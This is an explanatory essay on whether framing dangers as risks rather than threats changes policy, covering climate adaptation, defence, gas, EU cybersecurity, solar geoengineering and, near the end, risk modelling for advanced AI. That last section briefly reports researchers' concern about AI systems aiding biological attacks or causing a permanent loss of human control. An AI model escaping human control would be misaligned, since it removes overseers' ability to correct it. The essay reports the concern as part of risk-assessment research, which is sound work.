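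All four cities publish maps online, but many of their digital tools and data are confidential. Barquet and colleagues attribute this to concerns about national security since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This secrecy is the clearest example in the study of something that keeps residents out of the discussion, and it comes from fear of an enemy, which is threat logic rather than risk logic.

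Karlson describes another possible effect, in which people who concentrate on the consequences of climate change lose sight of its causes. Stavanger seems to fit. It expects the sea to rise 22 cm more than the national recommendation assumes, and bases its rules for waterfront buildings on that expectation. It also aimed to cut direct emissions by 80% by 2030, but the measures in its action plan would have cut them by only 11%. However, a city can change its own building rules much more easily than it can change what residents drive or how local companies earn their money, so Stavanger might have had the same gap even if it hadn't treated adaptation as a risk.

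### Could this simply be normal politics?

Other RISKSEC studies of the same places come closer to describing their politics as normal. Barquet, Englund and Rhinard (2024), in *Climate adaptation in multi-level governance systems*, found some threat and risk language in Swedish adaptation policy, but mostly normal politics from the national government down to the municipalities. Jochemsen and Mees (2024), in *Securitization of local adaptation*, found risk terms, new risk tools and more involvement by risk and safety staff in Dordrecht, but also that officials there still handled adaptation as a task shared by every department. These researchers all worked on the four-city study too, so the differences can't simply reflect rival schools of thought.

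The method makes riskification hard to separate from normal politics. The framework that Mees and Surian used lists words that indicate riskification, including "long-term", "probability", "uncertainty" and "statistics". It has another list for threats but none for normal politics. A report on state pensions would contain most of the risk words, although few people would call that riskification. Barquet and colleagues conclude that the distinction between riskification and normal government seems to be eroding, but it may equally be that their method cannot detect the distinction.

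Whether flood protection has a standing claim to priority or must keep competing with other goods is a better guide than vocabulary to whether adaptation is still political. By this measure, Dordrecht's politics look fairly normal. One member of its adaptation team described how "everyone from different departments brings in its different requirements". The team then tries to reconcile these requirements, which is bargaining even if officials rather than politicians do it.

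Stavanger looks more riskified. Norwegian law requires every municipality to analyse the dangers it faces, and every developer of new land to have a risk analysis done first. Stavanger used to let some builders depart from its plans without an analysis that took the future climate into account, but it now always requires one, and developers cannot negotiate an exemption.

Even in Stavanger, risk language is common only in some offices. The municipality's general risk analysis of 2020 mentions risk 89 times, and a consultants' report on climate risk mentions it about a thousand times, but the city's strategy for business and industry never does. Stavanger depends largely on oil and gas, so the most divisive question about climate change there is what will support its economy in future. If that question is missing from public debate, risk language in the business strategy cannot explain its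 absence.

### The case for risk assessment

Defenders of risk assessment can argue that it gives adaptation legal duties, steady attention and money, which open political competition often fails to provide. The evidence is strongest for legal duties. Norway's rules on risk analysis apply whether or not a mayor cares about floods, and Swedish municipalities must also consider climate risks in their plans. Such rules remove a choice from everyday politics, but this is not always a loss. Few people want councillors to vote on each building's fire exits, for example. The rules are still democratic because an elected parliament made them in public and can change them.

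The evidence on attention is more mixed. Stavanger led or joined 51 projects on climate risk between 2006 and 2022, far more than one would expect if interest had faded after each storm. In Halmstad, officials kept adaptation going although politicians were not interested. Critics can fairly call this government by experts, but those officials were also the only people in town still planning for the next flood. Yet all those projects and analyses never led Stavanger's politicians to adopt an adaptation plan, so the officials' work did not result in a public decision about the city's future.

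Risk assessment has done least to secure money. None of the four cities had a dedicated stream of national funding for adaptation. They paid for it from ordinary departmental budgets and temporary grants, and Dordrecht promoted itself as a testing ground partly to win such grants. Halmstad's politicians did provide more money after a flood at Getinge in 2014, but they were responding to the flood rather than to a risk assessment. Stavanger's officials obtained a cost-benefit analysis of measures against heavy rain and rising seas, a risk tool they could use in political arguments to justify spending.

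The largest sum is the Dutch Delta Fund, which provides about €1.25 billion a year until 2032. Mees and Surian trace it to the country's long struggle with water, especially the river floods of 1993 and 1995, rather than to climate policy. This seems only partly right, because the committee whose advice led to the fund began work in 2007 after the government asked it how to protect the country from the effects of climate change. Long-standing fears of flooding probably made the spending acceptable, while forecasts of sea level rise helped determine when the government provided the money and for how long.

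Dutch flood policy also shows that people can settle a question of values openly and still express the answer as a risk. Suppose one dike protects city property worth €10 billion and another protects rural property worth €100 million. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in any year, and a failure would destroy everything behind it.

0.001 × €10 billion = €10 million a year

0.001 × €100 million = €100,000 a year

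An official who wanted only to reduce expected losses would spend almost everything on the city. But since 2017 Dutch law has also aimed to ensure that, by 2050, nobody who lives behind a dike has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood in any year. The farmers are therefore entitled to protection even if their barns are worth little. Parliament made this choice about fairness, and engineers now work out how high the dikes must be to meet the standard.

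This answers the claim that risk methods always hide values well, but not the complaint that they narrow the choices. Setting a minimum level of safety behind the dikes doesn't settle whether people should keep building there. Barquet and colleagues worry most about such questions, because a city that assumes it can manage floods with familiar methods may never discuss larger changes. They suggest studying whether presenting the threat as existential would bring adaptation more attention and resources. It might, but the confidentiality of data in the four cities suggests that a government preoccupied with threats also tells its citizens less.

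### A stronger test

A better study would compare places that adopt risk methods with similar places that have not yet done so. Suppose a government makes climate risk analysis compulsory in 50 municipalities now and in another 50 three years later, choosing the groups by lot. Researchers could count how often councils debate flooding. Say that the average falls from 8 debates a year to 5 in the first group, and from 8 to 7 in the group that is still waiting. The effect of the new rule would be:

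(5 − 8) − (7 − 8) = −2 debates a year

Subtracting the change in the waiting group removes the effect of anything that affected both groups, such as a run of dry summers. Two fewer debates would support the charge of depoliticization but would not prove it. Councils might debate less because the analysis had settled a factual dispute, or because councillors no longer felt able to question the experts. To tell these apart, researchers would have to find out who decided where to build and whom to protect, and whether residents who objected could change those decisions. They should also record spending and the number of homes at risk, in case councils that debate less protect people better.

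Karlson reports a related criticism that existing studies overlook the risk routines local governments already had. Stavanger had such routines before anyone applied them to climate change. Researchers who arrive afterwards may attribute decades-old habits to riskification, so they need records from before the change. They should also mix in school and transport plans, and have people sort the documents without knowing which city each came from. If the sorters found as much riskification in a bus-lane plan as in a flood plan, the categories would need more work.

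The choice of places also matters, since RISKSEC concentrated on three rich countries with capable local governments and a lot of water. Related work has extended its questions to other settings. In 2024 a master's student at Stavanger compared flood adaptation in Antwerp and Rotterdam, and Morsut and Rhinard (2025), in *The collective securitisation of climate change*, examined adaptation policy in the United Nations and the European Union. Cities where many people lack a secure right to their homes would be a harder test, because officials there can use a risk map to decide who has to leave.

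A risk map can also lead people to make demands of the government. In Bogotá, the city government maps hillsides where landslides are likely and helps poor households in the most dangerous zones to move. Because the official designation can entitle residents to new housing, some have pressed the authorities to declare their homes at risk. Technical experts draw the zones, much as they do in Halmstad, but people who live near the boundaries have strong reasons to dispute them.

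## Does risk language change what defence, energy and cyber policy do?

In the four cities, fear of an enemy was a clearer reason for keeping flood data from the public than risk language was. Armies, energy ministries and cyber agencies are a harder test, because many of them had enemies, secrets and coercive powers long before they adopted risk language. This language might restrain the use of emergency powers, since long-term precautions seldom need them. It might expand what these institutions see as their responsibility, because almost anything can be a risk. Or it might change little except how officials write. Finding out requires comparing the institutions' language with their budgets, mandates, legal powers and secrecy.

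### British security strategy and the defence cuts

*National security risks?* traces the words "threat" and "risk" through British defence and security documents from 1998 to 2011. In 1998 the Ministry of Defence used them almost interchangeably, warning of "new risks which threaten our security". By 2010 officials distinguished them more clearly. Climate change, pandemics and distant wars were usually called risks, while terrorism and organized crime were usually called threats. Ministers still preferred "threat" in their forewords, where they wanted the reader's attention.

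Terrorism is the most informative case, because Aradau and van Munster treated the war on terror as a leading example of government through risk. The ministry listed terrorism as one of several possible risks in 1998, but in 2002 it wrote of enemies and the need to "eliminate terrorism". As with the Belmarsh detentions, British officials mostly defended their precautionary measures by pointing to a direct and urgent threat. This fits Corry's table better than Clapton's immigration cases do. But it is evidence only about public justifications, and officials may have reasoned differently in private.

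Risk language was more useful for justifying budget cuts. In 2010 a new government trying to reduce the deficit sorted dangers into three tiers by likelihood and impact, and presented its defence cuts as informed by the ranking. Defence spending was due to fall by about 8% in real terms over four years. The deficit would probably have led to cuts anyway, but the ranking made them look like the result of a calculation.

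The ranking had less influence on what the armed forces did. In 2012 a parliamentary committee found no sign that the strategy had affected later decisions, including the choice to intervene in Libya but not in Syria. Risk language leaves a government free to weigh a risk and decide to do nothing, which is awkward once it has announced a threat.

The study concludes that the rise of risk was significant but did not produce a new concept of security. The focus on risk helped officials bring climate change and distant conflicts into security policy, although some of the results were short-lived. For example, the Foreign Office appointed a rear admiral as climate and energy security envoy but discontinued the post at the end of 2012.

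### How a national risk register ranks dangers

Since 2008 the British government has kept a classified assessment of the emergencies the country might face and published a shorter version, the National Risk Register. For the 2012 edition, experts used historical records and numerical analysis to estimate how likely each emergency was. They scored its impact from 0 to 5 on each of five kinds of harm. Officials plotted likelihood against impact on a chart so that the most likely and most harmful emergencies stood out.

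Suppose a country scores two equally likely emergencies in this way and averages the five scores.

| | Deaths | Illness or injury | Psychological impact | Social disruption | Economic harm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Heatwave** | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| **Failure of bank payments** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2.4 |

The two occupy the same point on the chart, although one kills thousands of people and the other none. By averaging, officials have decided that enough economic harm can count as much as many deaths. A minister who sees only the chart will not know that officials made this choice.

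The scores also hide large differences. If a 5 for deaths means "more than 1,000", an emergency that kills 1,500 people gets the same score as one that kills 150,000. Because each emergency has its own point, the chart doesn't show that a storm may cut off the electricity, which stops the water pumps, which closes the hospitals.

Another reason the method fits deliberate attacks badly is that a terrorist may well respond to stronger defences by choosing a less protected target, whereas strengthening a dike does not make a river rise somewhere else. Slow changes also fit it badly, since they have no specific date when the emergency occurs. The British government now assesses these "chronic" risks separately and published its first analysis of them in 2025.

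A high rank also does not guarantee preparation. Pandemic influenza was at or near the top of the British risk register for years, yet in 2024 the public inquiry into Covid-19 found that the country had planned for the wrong pandemic.

### Armed forces and climate change

*Climate change, security and military organizations* (Söder 2023) analyses 24 policies and reports from the Swedish Armed Forces, totalling more than 1,400 pages, along with public statements from 2016 to 2020. Using the framework of Diez, von Lucke and Wellmann, Söder found that the forces' description of climate change moved from "territorial danger" towards "territorial risk". Earlier documents focused on geopolitical change, especially in the Arctic, while later ones described climate change as making both Sweden and its armed forces more vulnerable.

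The main cause seems to have been a government regulation on climate adaptation, which took effect in January 2019 and also applied to dozens of civilian agencies. The forces then developed a method for analysing climate risks, to be used for every unit, operation and region, with an update at least every five years. They also wrote an action plan, which is not public. Söder notes that most of the measures so far consisted of gathering knowledge, planning and exploring new methods. Soldiers helped fight large wildfires in 2014 and 2018, but supporting civilian authorities in a crisis was already an established task and did not result from the new risk language.

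Sweden's large increases in military spending came later and for a different reason. It spent about 1.2% of its national income on its military in 2020. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it responded to an identifiable enemy by raising this to more than 2% and joining NATO.

Estève (2021), in *Preparing the French military to a warming world*, reaches a more critical conclusion about how the French military has talked about climate change since the 2015 Paris climate conference. Estève found that officers redescribed familiar problems, such as migration and armed conflict, as effects of the climate, which made the problems seem more urgent. Officers also treated climate change as a source of risk, and the resulting uncertainty let them connect it to more and more subjects, including terrorism and illegal fishing. Estève argues that both practices help to legitimize military solutions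 and expand the forces' scope of intervention.

The French record supports the claim about scope better than the claim about intervention. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces lists a Defence and Climate Observatory launched in 2016, an energy strategy from 2020 and a climate and defence strategy from 2022. *Climate Change and the French Armed Forces*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, adds that the military now needs its own climate expertise. These changes add tasks and posts but no new powers to use force. The French navy already policed illegal fishing before anyone presented it as a climate problem.

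### Gas in Britain and Poland

Russia's disputes with Ukraine interrupted gas deliveries to Europe in January 2006 and January 2009. *European Energy Union?* (Judge and Maltby, 2017) compares how Britain and Poland responded between 2006 and 2015. Both governments were reacting to the same events, so the study is closer to a controlled comparison than the military studies are.

Poland lost a third of its Russian gas imports in 2006 and 45% of its supplies in 2009. In 2007 its government called dependence on a single source of oil and gas "the greatest external threat to our security". The state kept control of the pipeline operator and of the company that made 89% of gas sales in 2014. It was slow to apply EU competition rules and supported a rule that could stop non-EU companies from owning pipelines. Judge and Maltby classify this as securitization.

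British officials were much calmer, although the country went from importing no gas on balance in 2003 to importing 45% of what it used in 2014. Judge and Maltby call their approach riskification. A 2007 policy paper stated that imports were not in themselves a threat but brought "new associated risks". The government set up an energy department in 2008, reported to Parliament on the risks every year, and tested whether Britain could manage a winter in which Russia sent Europe no gas. It declined to build a strategic gas reserve, which it thought would be expensive and might discourage companies from building their own storage.

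Poland's reliance on one gas supplier, Russia, and its history with Russia mattered more than the amount of gas it used. Gas use does not explain the difference between the two countries, because in 2014 gas supplied 28% of Britain's energy and 16% of Poland's. Russian gas met about a tenth of Polish energy needs.

It is less clear that the language explains the policies. The Polish state already ran the gas industry before 2006, and trade unions and established energy companies had their own reasons to oppose competition. Britain had privatized its industry in the 1980s and 1990s. Judge and Maltby argue that governments used to directing a market find threat language easier to adopt, while governments that rely on private companies tend to use risk language. On that account, each government chose words that suited what it was already doing. Keeping an existing state monopoly is also a weak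 example of an exceptional measure.

The European Commission hoped that shared worries about supply would persuade member states to accept a common energy policy. Researchers disagree about how well this worked. *European Union Energy Policy in the 21st Century* describes the present system as a successful riskification, in which the Commission consistently presented dependence on imports as a risk. Judge and Maltby doubt that a common policy can make much progress while governments disagree about what kind of danger they face. The Geneva Graduate Institute reports partial success. The Commission gained new powers to collect and share information, but protection against gas shortages was left to small groups of neighbouring states.

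The war in Ukraine then changed the policies of both kinds of government. In 2022 the EU set targets for saving gas and imposed a levy on the profits of fossil fuel companies. It did so under a treaty clause for serious supply difficulties, which does not require the European Parliament's consent. The British government, which had trusted the market to provide security, capped household energy prices. Years of risk language had not ruled out emergency measures in either place, but neither government took them until Russia had cut its deliveries and prices had soared.

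### From computer failures to computer attackers

EU cybersecurity policy moved in the opposite direction to the Swedish forces, from risk towards threat. In its first cybersecurity strategy, in 2013, the Commission warned that incidents could result from crime, terrorism or hostile states, but also from natural disasters and "unintentional mistakes". The introduction to the 2020 strategy mentioned only malicious attacks. The Commission now wanted a network of centres to detect attacks, a Joint Cyber Unit that could send experts to a country in trouble, and a clearer policy of deterrence.

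Word counts faintly show the same shift. "Deterrence" and "diplomacy" first appeared in 2020, while words associated with risk became very slightly less common. Such counts are crude, but in interviews held mainly in 2021, most of 13 European cybersecurity officials and practitioners also described a stronger focus on attackers. Some feared that this was drawing attention and money away from ordinary failures, which involve no attacker. One such failure occurred in July 2024, when a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

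The older risk logic nevertheless produced much of the binding law. According to *Risks and Compliance with the EU’s Core Cyber Security Legislation* (2025), a 2019 act tasked the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and several coordination groups with considering cross-border risks and developing risk-based certification schemes. The 2022 NIS2 directive requires many more companies and public bodies to manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents. The maximum fine for the most important companies is at least €10 million.

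Member states resisted the plans that came closer to national defence. They insisted that ENISA provide operational support only when a government asked for it, that information sharing remain voluntary, and that the new directive not cover national security bodies. One official said that a major cyber crisis "will always be about national security", which was hard to reconcile with the idea of an EU task force. The Joint Cyber Unit was never created in the form the Commission had proposed.

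Christou, in *The collective securitization of cyberspace in the European Union*, similarly found that major attacks prompted urgent reviews, but new policies then developed gradually within the EU's normal politics. The EU has strong powers to regulate its market but weak ones over national security, so it can do more about a problem that people regard as a risk to business. Here risk language did widen an institution's reach, through ordinary legislation that companies can challenge in court and the European Parliament can amend.

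### Ecosystem collapse and the climate after 2025

The UK government's *National security assessment on global ecosystems* (2026) combines the language of security and risk. It describes ecosystem collapse as a threat to Britain's security and prosperity, and warns of conflict, migration and competition for food, but its method comes from risk and intelligence analysis. Officials assessed a reasonable worst case, and stated separately how likely each outcome was and how confident they were in that judgement.

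Officials found a "realistic possibility", which in British intelligence means a probability of about 40% to just under 50%, that coral reefs in South East Asia and the northern forests of Russia and Canada would start to collapse from 2030. As Aven recommends, they reported their confidence in the overall judgement alongside the probability. Their confidence was low because scientists do not know exactly where the thresholds lie. The thresholds could be closer than anyone thinks, so low confidence is not reassuring.

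The measures are much milder than the warnings. The assessment is meant to support security planning, and it gives nobody new powers or money. Britain imports 40% of its food, and the officials thought that unless the country made its food system much more resilient, it was unlikely to keep itself fed if ecosystem collapse led to a struggle over supplies. That calls for a long programme of the kind Corry describes, but the assessment identifies the need for one without starting it. Chmutina and colleagues noticed a similar gap in earlier British policy in *Implications of transforming climate change risks into security risks*. Officials called climate change a "risk multiplier", which implied that they could deal with it by doing more of what they already did.

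The government was also reluctant to publish the assessment. RUSI's *We Need to Talk About Ecosystem Collapse* says it was due in October 2025 and that Downing Street reportedly delayed it. According to The Oxford Scientist's *Biodiversity loss poses national security threat, new government report finds*, officials had reportedly thought the conclusions "too negative", and the assessment came out on 20 January 2026 after a campaigner made a freedom of information request. The delay looks more like political embarrassment than a need to keep secrets from an enemy. Once the assessment was published, critics could use it. The House of Commons Library listed a parliamentary debate on it for September 2026, and another for November on a petition for a national briefing on climate and nature risks, which had over 130,000 signatures.

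Iceland's government used stronger language in 2025, when it brought the possible collapse of the Atlantic current that warms northern Europe before the National Security Council as a potential existential threat. It responded by coordinating ministries, supporting research and planning for the worst case. Officials had used the language of securitization to start a programme of risk management, much as Methmann and Rothe would expect.

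The United States has removed climate change from much of its security policy. In January 2025 Donald Trump revoked a 2021 order that had put the climate at the centre of foreign and security policy. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wrote that the department "does not do climate change crap", and the Pentagon cancelled 91 social science studies, some of them on the effects of climate change. The government no longer treats the subject as a security problem, so its policy follows neither threat logic nor risk logic. AFP's *Global warming is a security threat and armies must adapt* (2025) quotes the analyst Erin Sikorsky's objection that the climate "doesn't care who's president". Hegseth's instructions still left commanders free to assess the effects of weather on operations and to make bases more resilient, so a base could go on raising its sea wall if the work was not described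 as a response to climate change.

On the day he revoked the climate order, Trump also declared a national energy emergency, although the country was producing record amounts of oil and gas. The Interior Department used the declaration to shorten some environmental reviews to 14 or 28 days. Both the declaration and the shortened reviews followed threat logic, and they favoured the fuels that cause most of the warming.

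### Words and measures compared

| Case | What officials said | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| **British security strategy, 2010** | Mostly risk, but threat for terrorism | Justified defence cuts |
| **Swedish forces and climate** | Risk | Analysed and planned, with an unpublished action plan |
| **French forces and climate** | Risk, with growing urgency | Created an observatory and new strategies |
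| **British gas, 2006–2015** | Risk | Monitored supplies and left most decisions to companies |
| **Polish gas, 2006–2015** | Threat | Kept state control and delayed competition |
| **EU cybersecurity** | Risk, then also threat | Regulated companies, but gained little operational power |
| **British ecosystem assessment, 2026** | Both | Published late, with no new powers or money |
| **US energy, 2025** | Threat | Used emergency powers to speed up permits |

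In these cases, emergency powers came with claims of a direct and urgent danger, as Corry's theory predicts. But such claims did not always lead to emergency powers, since Iceland spoke of an existential threat and responded with research. Risk language led to wider mandates where an institution could already make binding rules, as the EU could for companies. Elsewhere it mostly led to assessments. Secrecy was not closely tied to either kind of language. The Swedish forces withheld a plan for adapting to the weather, while the British government published its gas stress tests.

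None of this shows that risk language restrains anyone. Governments may call a danger a risk because they have already decided not to do anything drastic about it. A better test would be an institution that changes its vocabulary while the danger stays the same, and the Pentagon has come close to doing that. If American bases spend as much on flood protection in 2028 as they did in 2024, the change in wording will have mattered less than both supporters and critics of risk language believed.

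## Can risk methods handle harms that have never happened?

The Pentagon can check its flood estimates against storms that have hit its bases. Nobody has such records for a technology that no country has used, or for a disaster that has never occurred. Governments that follow risk logic are supposed to prepare for harms that may be far in the future, so it matters whether anyone can estimate those harms well enough to guide action.

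### Two ways to lose one life a year

Suppose a country has an old chemical plant and a new laboratory. Each year, there is a 1 in 100 chance that an accident at the plant kills 100 people, and a 1 in 1 million chance that an accident at the laboratory kills 1 million.

0.01 × 100 = 1 expected death a year

0.000001 × 1,000,000 = 1 expected death a year

A regulator who looked only at expected deaths would spend the same amount on the laboratory as on the chemical works. Many people would refuse, and they could have good reason. A million deaths would destroy a city, including the hospitals and public offices it needed to recover, so the harm could be far more than 10,000 times as bad as losing 100 people. Some people also follow a rule of avoiding the worst possible outcome, however unlikely. Following that rule would mean closing the laboratory at once, but it would also mean forbidding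 almost anything that could conceivably end in catastrophe. Others might prefer the laboratory because, over a century, it has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing people, while the chemical works has about a 63% chance.

The two probabilities also differ in how well anyone can know them. Suppose the true figure for the laboratory is 100 times higher than the estimate:

0.0001 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

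The same hundredfold underestimate at the chemical works would mean an accident every year, which people would soon notice. At the laboratory, they might never notice, because fifty years without an accident would be 99.995% likely if the original estimate were right and still 99.5% likely if it were 100 times too low. A clean record is therefore almost no help in judging which figure is correct.

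Even a small doubt about the estimate can outweigh the estimate itself. Suppose the regulator is 95% sure that the laboratory's figure is right, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is 100 times too low:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100 = 5.95 expected deaths a year

About five-sixths of this total comes from the chance that the analysts made a mistake. Aven's advice to report the strength of the knowledge behind a number is therefore essential for extreme risks, where a regulator may reduce danger more by checking the analysis than by adding another safety valve.

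### Weighing one danger against another

Solar geoengineering means reflecting some sunlight back into space to cool the planet. In the most studied version, aircraft would release tiny reflective particles 20 to 25 kilometres above the ground. Volcanoes provide some evidence that this would work. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. But an eruption is a single event, and a geoengineering programme might have to run for many decades. The programme would also leave carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep becoming more acidic.

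Supporters of **risk-risk comparison** want governments to weigh the danger of using solar radiation modification against the danger of warming without it. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025), in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification*, argue that governments tend to concentrate on one risk and neglect how their remedy affects other risks. For example, a sea wall can damage marine life, and air conditioning can add to the emissions that cause warming. They want analysts to list the good and bad effects of every climate policy and look for policies that reduce several risks together.

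The main strength of this approach is that it treats refusing to act as a decision that can also harm people. If geoengineering would prevent many deaths from heat, its dangers alone are not enough reason to reject it. But Wiener and colleagues list many dangers, including acid rain, slower recovery of the ozone layer and conflict over who controls the global temperature. Governments might also relax their efforts to cut emissions. Another danger is termination shock, in which a programme suddenly stops and the warming it had been masking arrives within a few years.

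An invented example shows what the comparison can and cannot settle. Suppose warming would kill 500,000 people a year. Geoengineering would prevent 200,000 of those deaths, but its side effects would kill 50,000 people, so it would save 150,000 lives a year on balance. Now suppose that a termination shock would kill 20 million. The programme would save lives on average only if the yearly chance of a sudden stop, *p*, were low enough:

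*p* × 20,000,000 < 150,000

*p* < 0.75%

The programme would thus have to collapse less often than about once every 133 years. Climate scientists can help to estimate how many people would die in a termination shock, but how often one would happen depends on wars, elections and budgets. The calculation shows that whether to use geoengineering depends partly on how often political events would end the programme, but it doesn't settle the decision.

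### McLaren's limits

McLaren (2023), in *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering*, agrees that people should compare the risks but criticizes how experts have done it, partly for what they choose to compare. Geoengineering could reduce only part of the danger that remains after governments cut emissions and adapt, so analysts exaggerate its benefits if they compare it with the whole danger of unchecked warming. They may also leave out better alternatives, such as faster emissions cuts or local cooling.

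A risk-risk analysis can also be more optimistic about one policy than the other. McLaren calls *Solar Radiation Modification* (Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues, 2022) the most developed attempt at such an analysis, but objects that it combined well-run geoengineering with a more realistic, imperfect effort to cut emissions. In the invented example, the equivalent would be setting the chance of a sudden stop to zero while assuming that climate negotiations will keep failing. A fair comparison would assume that both policies are run well or that both are run badly.

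Wiener and colleagues have since answered some of these objections. They list political dangers alongside physical ones and examine emissions cuts and adaptation in the same way as geoengineering. But they do not try to quantify each risk, and McLaren's criticisms matter most when someone uses such a list to reach a verdict. They also disagree with McLaren about whether geoengineering would weaken efforts to cut emissions, reporting that many studies have found no such effect, or even the opposite. McLaren replies that dismissals of this danger typically rely on research into individuals, although companies have different incentives. This is a good reply, since an oil company could gain a great deal from a technology that made its product look less harmful.

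Neither side is neutral, because McLaren has signed a proposal for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering, and Wiener and Felgenhauer helped write the report that McLaren criticizes.

McLaren also compares two professional habits that correspond roughly to risk logic and threat logic. Technical experts treat risks as probabilities that they can measure and trade against each other, and will probably underestimate the dangers of geoengineering. Security officials look for worst cases and for opponents who adapt, and will probably overestimate the dangers and might move the research into secret programmes. McLaren thinks both habits take the decision away from democratic politics, and concludes that risk-risk analysis can inform political decisions but cannot replace them. Renn's framework similarly recommends wider participation where risks are uncertain or ambiguous.

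### How security experts see geoengineering

In *Scientific models versus power politics*, Corry, McLaren and Kornbech (2024) investigated how security professionals would understand geoengineering. They interviewed 19 experts from the United States, Canada, Britain, Denmark, Russia and NATO, and took notes at eight workshops. Many interviewees knew little about geoengineering, so the researchers showed them a short description based on a report by the US National Academies, then asked what they would need to know to judge its effects on security.

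Climate modellers often study a geoengineering programme that a single planner runs for the good of the whole world. The security experts instead assumed a world of rival states. They saw geoengineering as a way to gain power over other countries, and expected that a government developing it alone would set off a research race. A NATO official predicted that China would consider an American programme "the worst idea ever".

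More research would not necessarily reassure these experts. A government could use the technology for blackmail if scientists learned to control its effects precisely, and the effects would be dangerously unpredictable if they didn't. Better data might not settle arguments about blame either. In 2010, rumours spread in Russia that the United States had caused heatwaves and forest fires with experimental climate weapons. Once a real programme began, people could blame it for any drought or flood.

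Some climate analysts play down termination shock, partly because anyone who sabotaged a programme would suffer from the sudden warming too. But some of the experts interviewed thought a state might accept that harm to deter or pressure its rivals. If they are right, a sudden stop is more likely in any given year than an analyst would guess by considering only accidents.

Unlike a flood, a geoengineering disaster can become more likely when governments treat the technology as a threat, and this difference matters for Corry's theory. Those governments may race to develop geoengineering, plan attacks on it or look for ways to cancel its effects, all of which increase the danger. Threat logic therefore affects the probability that a risk analyst is trying to estimate, and an analyst who assumes a single benevolent planner leaves that effect out.

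The study is good evidence of how one group of professionals thinks, but weak evidence of how likely a conflict is. The researchers found their interviewees through existing contacts in Arctic security and left out China and most of the rest of the world. They also asked about emerging technologies in general just before introducing geoengineering. By then, interviewees had mentioned autonomous and biological weapons, which may have made military comparisons come to mind more easily.

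Other specialists are less worried. Sikorsky (2025), in *A Dose of Realism*, thinks an attack using geoengineering is unlikely at present for scientific and technical reasons, and that such scenarios distract from more realistic security problems. A contributor to SRM360's *Should SRM be seen as a security issue* accepts that quarrels over geoengineering could make a war between the United States and China more likely, but does not consider geoengineering itself a serious security issue. These views are compatible with much of what the interviewees feared, since distrust can do damage even if nobody builds a weapon.

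### From an AI system to a damaged hospital

Advanced AI raises a similar problem, although people already use it every day. Many safety researchers worry most about disasters that have not happened, such as a mass-casualty biological attack aided by AI or a permanent loss of human control. Laws increasingly require developers to assess such dangers but do not specify how.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends building **risk models**. Analysts trace the steps from a hazard (a source of danger) to a harm, and estimate how likely each step is and how much damage would follow. For example, an AI system's ability to write malicious code is a hazard. It leads to harm only if someone uses the code, gets past a victim's defences and does damage.

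Suppose criminals try to break into a country's hospitals and lock their records until they receive a ransom. The figures below are invented.

| | Without AI | With a new AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Attempts a year** | 200 | 300 |
| **Chance of getting in** | 20% | 30% |
| **Chance of then avoiding detection** | 25% | 30% |
| **Chance of then locking the records** | 50% | 60% |
| **Successful attacks a year** | 5 | 16.2 |
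| **Yearly damage, at €4 million an attack** | €20 million | €64.8 million |

No single input rises by more than half, but the damage more than triples because the increases multiply. The chain also shows where protection would help. If hospitals halved the attackers' chance of avoiding detection, they would halve the damage.

A **risk threshold** is a level of risk above which a developer must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying a release. Suppose the threshold is €50 million of extra damage a year. The new AI system adds €44.8 million, so the developer may release it. But if the criminals' chance of getting in were 35% instead of 30%, the system would add €55.6 million and exceed the threshold. The decision depends on a difference that may be impossible to measure before the release.

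AI developers' own thresholds mostly describe what a system can do rather than a level of expected harm. For example, a developer may promise stronger precautions if a system gives "meaningful uplift" to someone trying to make a biological weapon. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) think this wording identifies a real concern but is too vague to enforce consistently.

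### Why reactors are easier

Engineers have estimated the chances of disasters without waiting for them to happen. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale attempt to calculate the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident. No American commercial reactor had released a large amount of radiation, but pumps, valves and pipes had failed many times. The analysts worked out which combinations of failures could melt a reactor's core, then used the probabilities of the separate failures to calculate how likely each combination was.

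The study's account of how reactors fail proved more reliable than its overall figures. In 1978, a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident involved a small loss of coolant and operator errors, both of which the study had identified as important dangers.

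This method depends on engineers being able to specify and limit the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, conclude that nuclear power and aerospace often meet this condition but frontier AI does not. Frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose ones, can do a vast range of tasks in settings their developers never tested. Outcomes also depend on who uses the systems and how well others defend themselves.

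Older industries do not rely on probabilities alone, either. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that each combines estimates of risk with firm guarantees against unacceptable events. A reactor, for example, may have to withstand the rupture of its largest cooling pipe, however unlikely that is. AI developers cannot yet offer comparable guarantees because they train their systems on data instead of building them from parts whose behaviour they understand. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research into AI whose safety developers can prove.

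### What the workshop left unsolved

Better evidence would help with some of the problems the workshop discussed. Tests can show that an AI system can write malicious code, but not how often criminals would succeed with it. Records of cyber attacks rarely include whether the attackers used AI. The "without AI" column in the hospital example will become harder to fill in as criminals adopt AI for ordinary work and unaided attacks disappear.

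Analysts often fill such gaps by asking experts for estimates, but few people know enough about both AI and a field such as biological weapons. Some researchers have therefore asked AI systems to answer as experts would. This is cheap, and the answers have sometimes closely matched those of human experts. But the method is partly circular, because the systems giving the estimates resemble those being assessed and may share their flaws.

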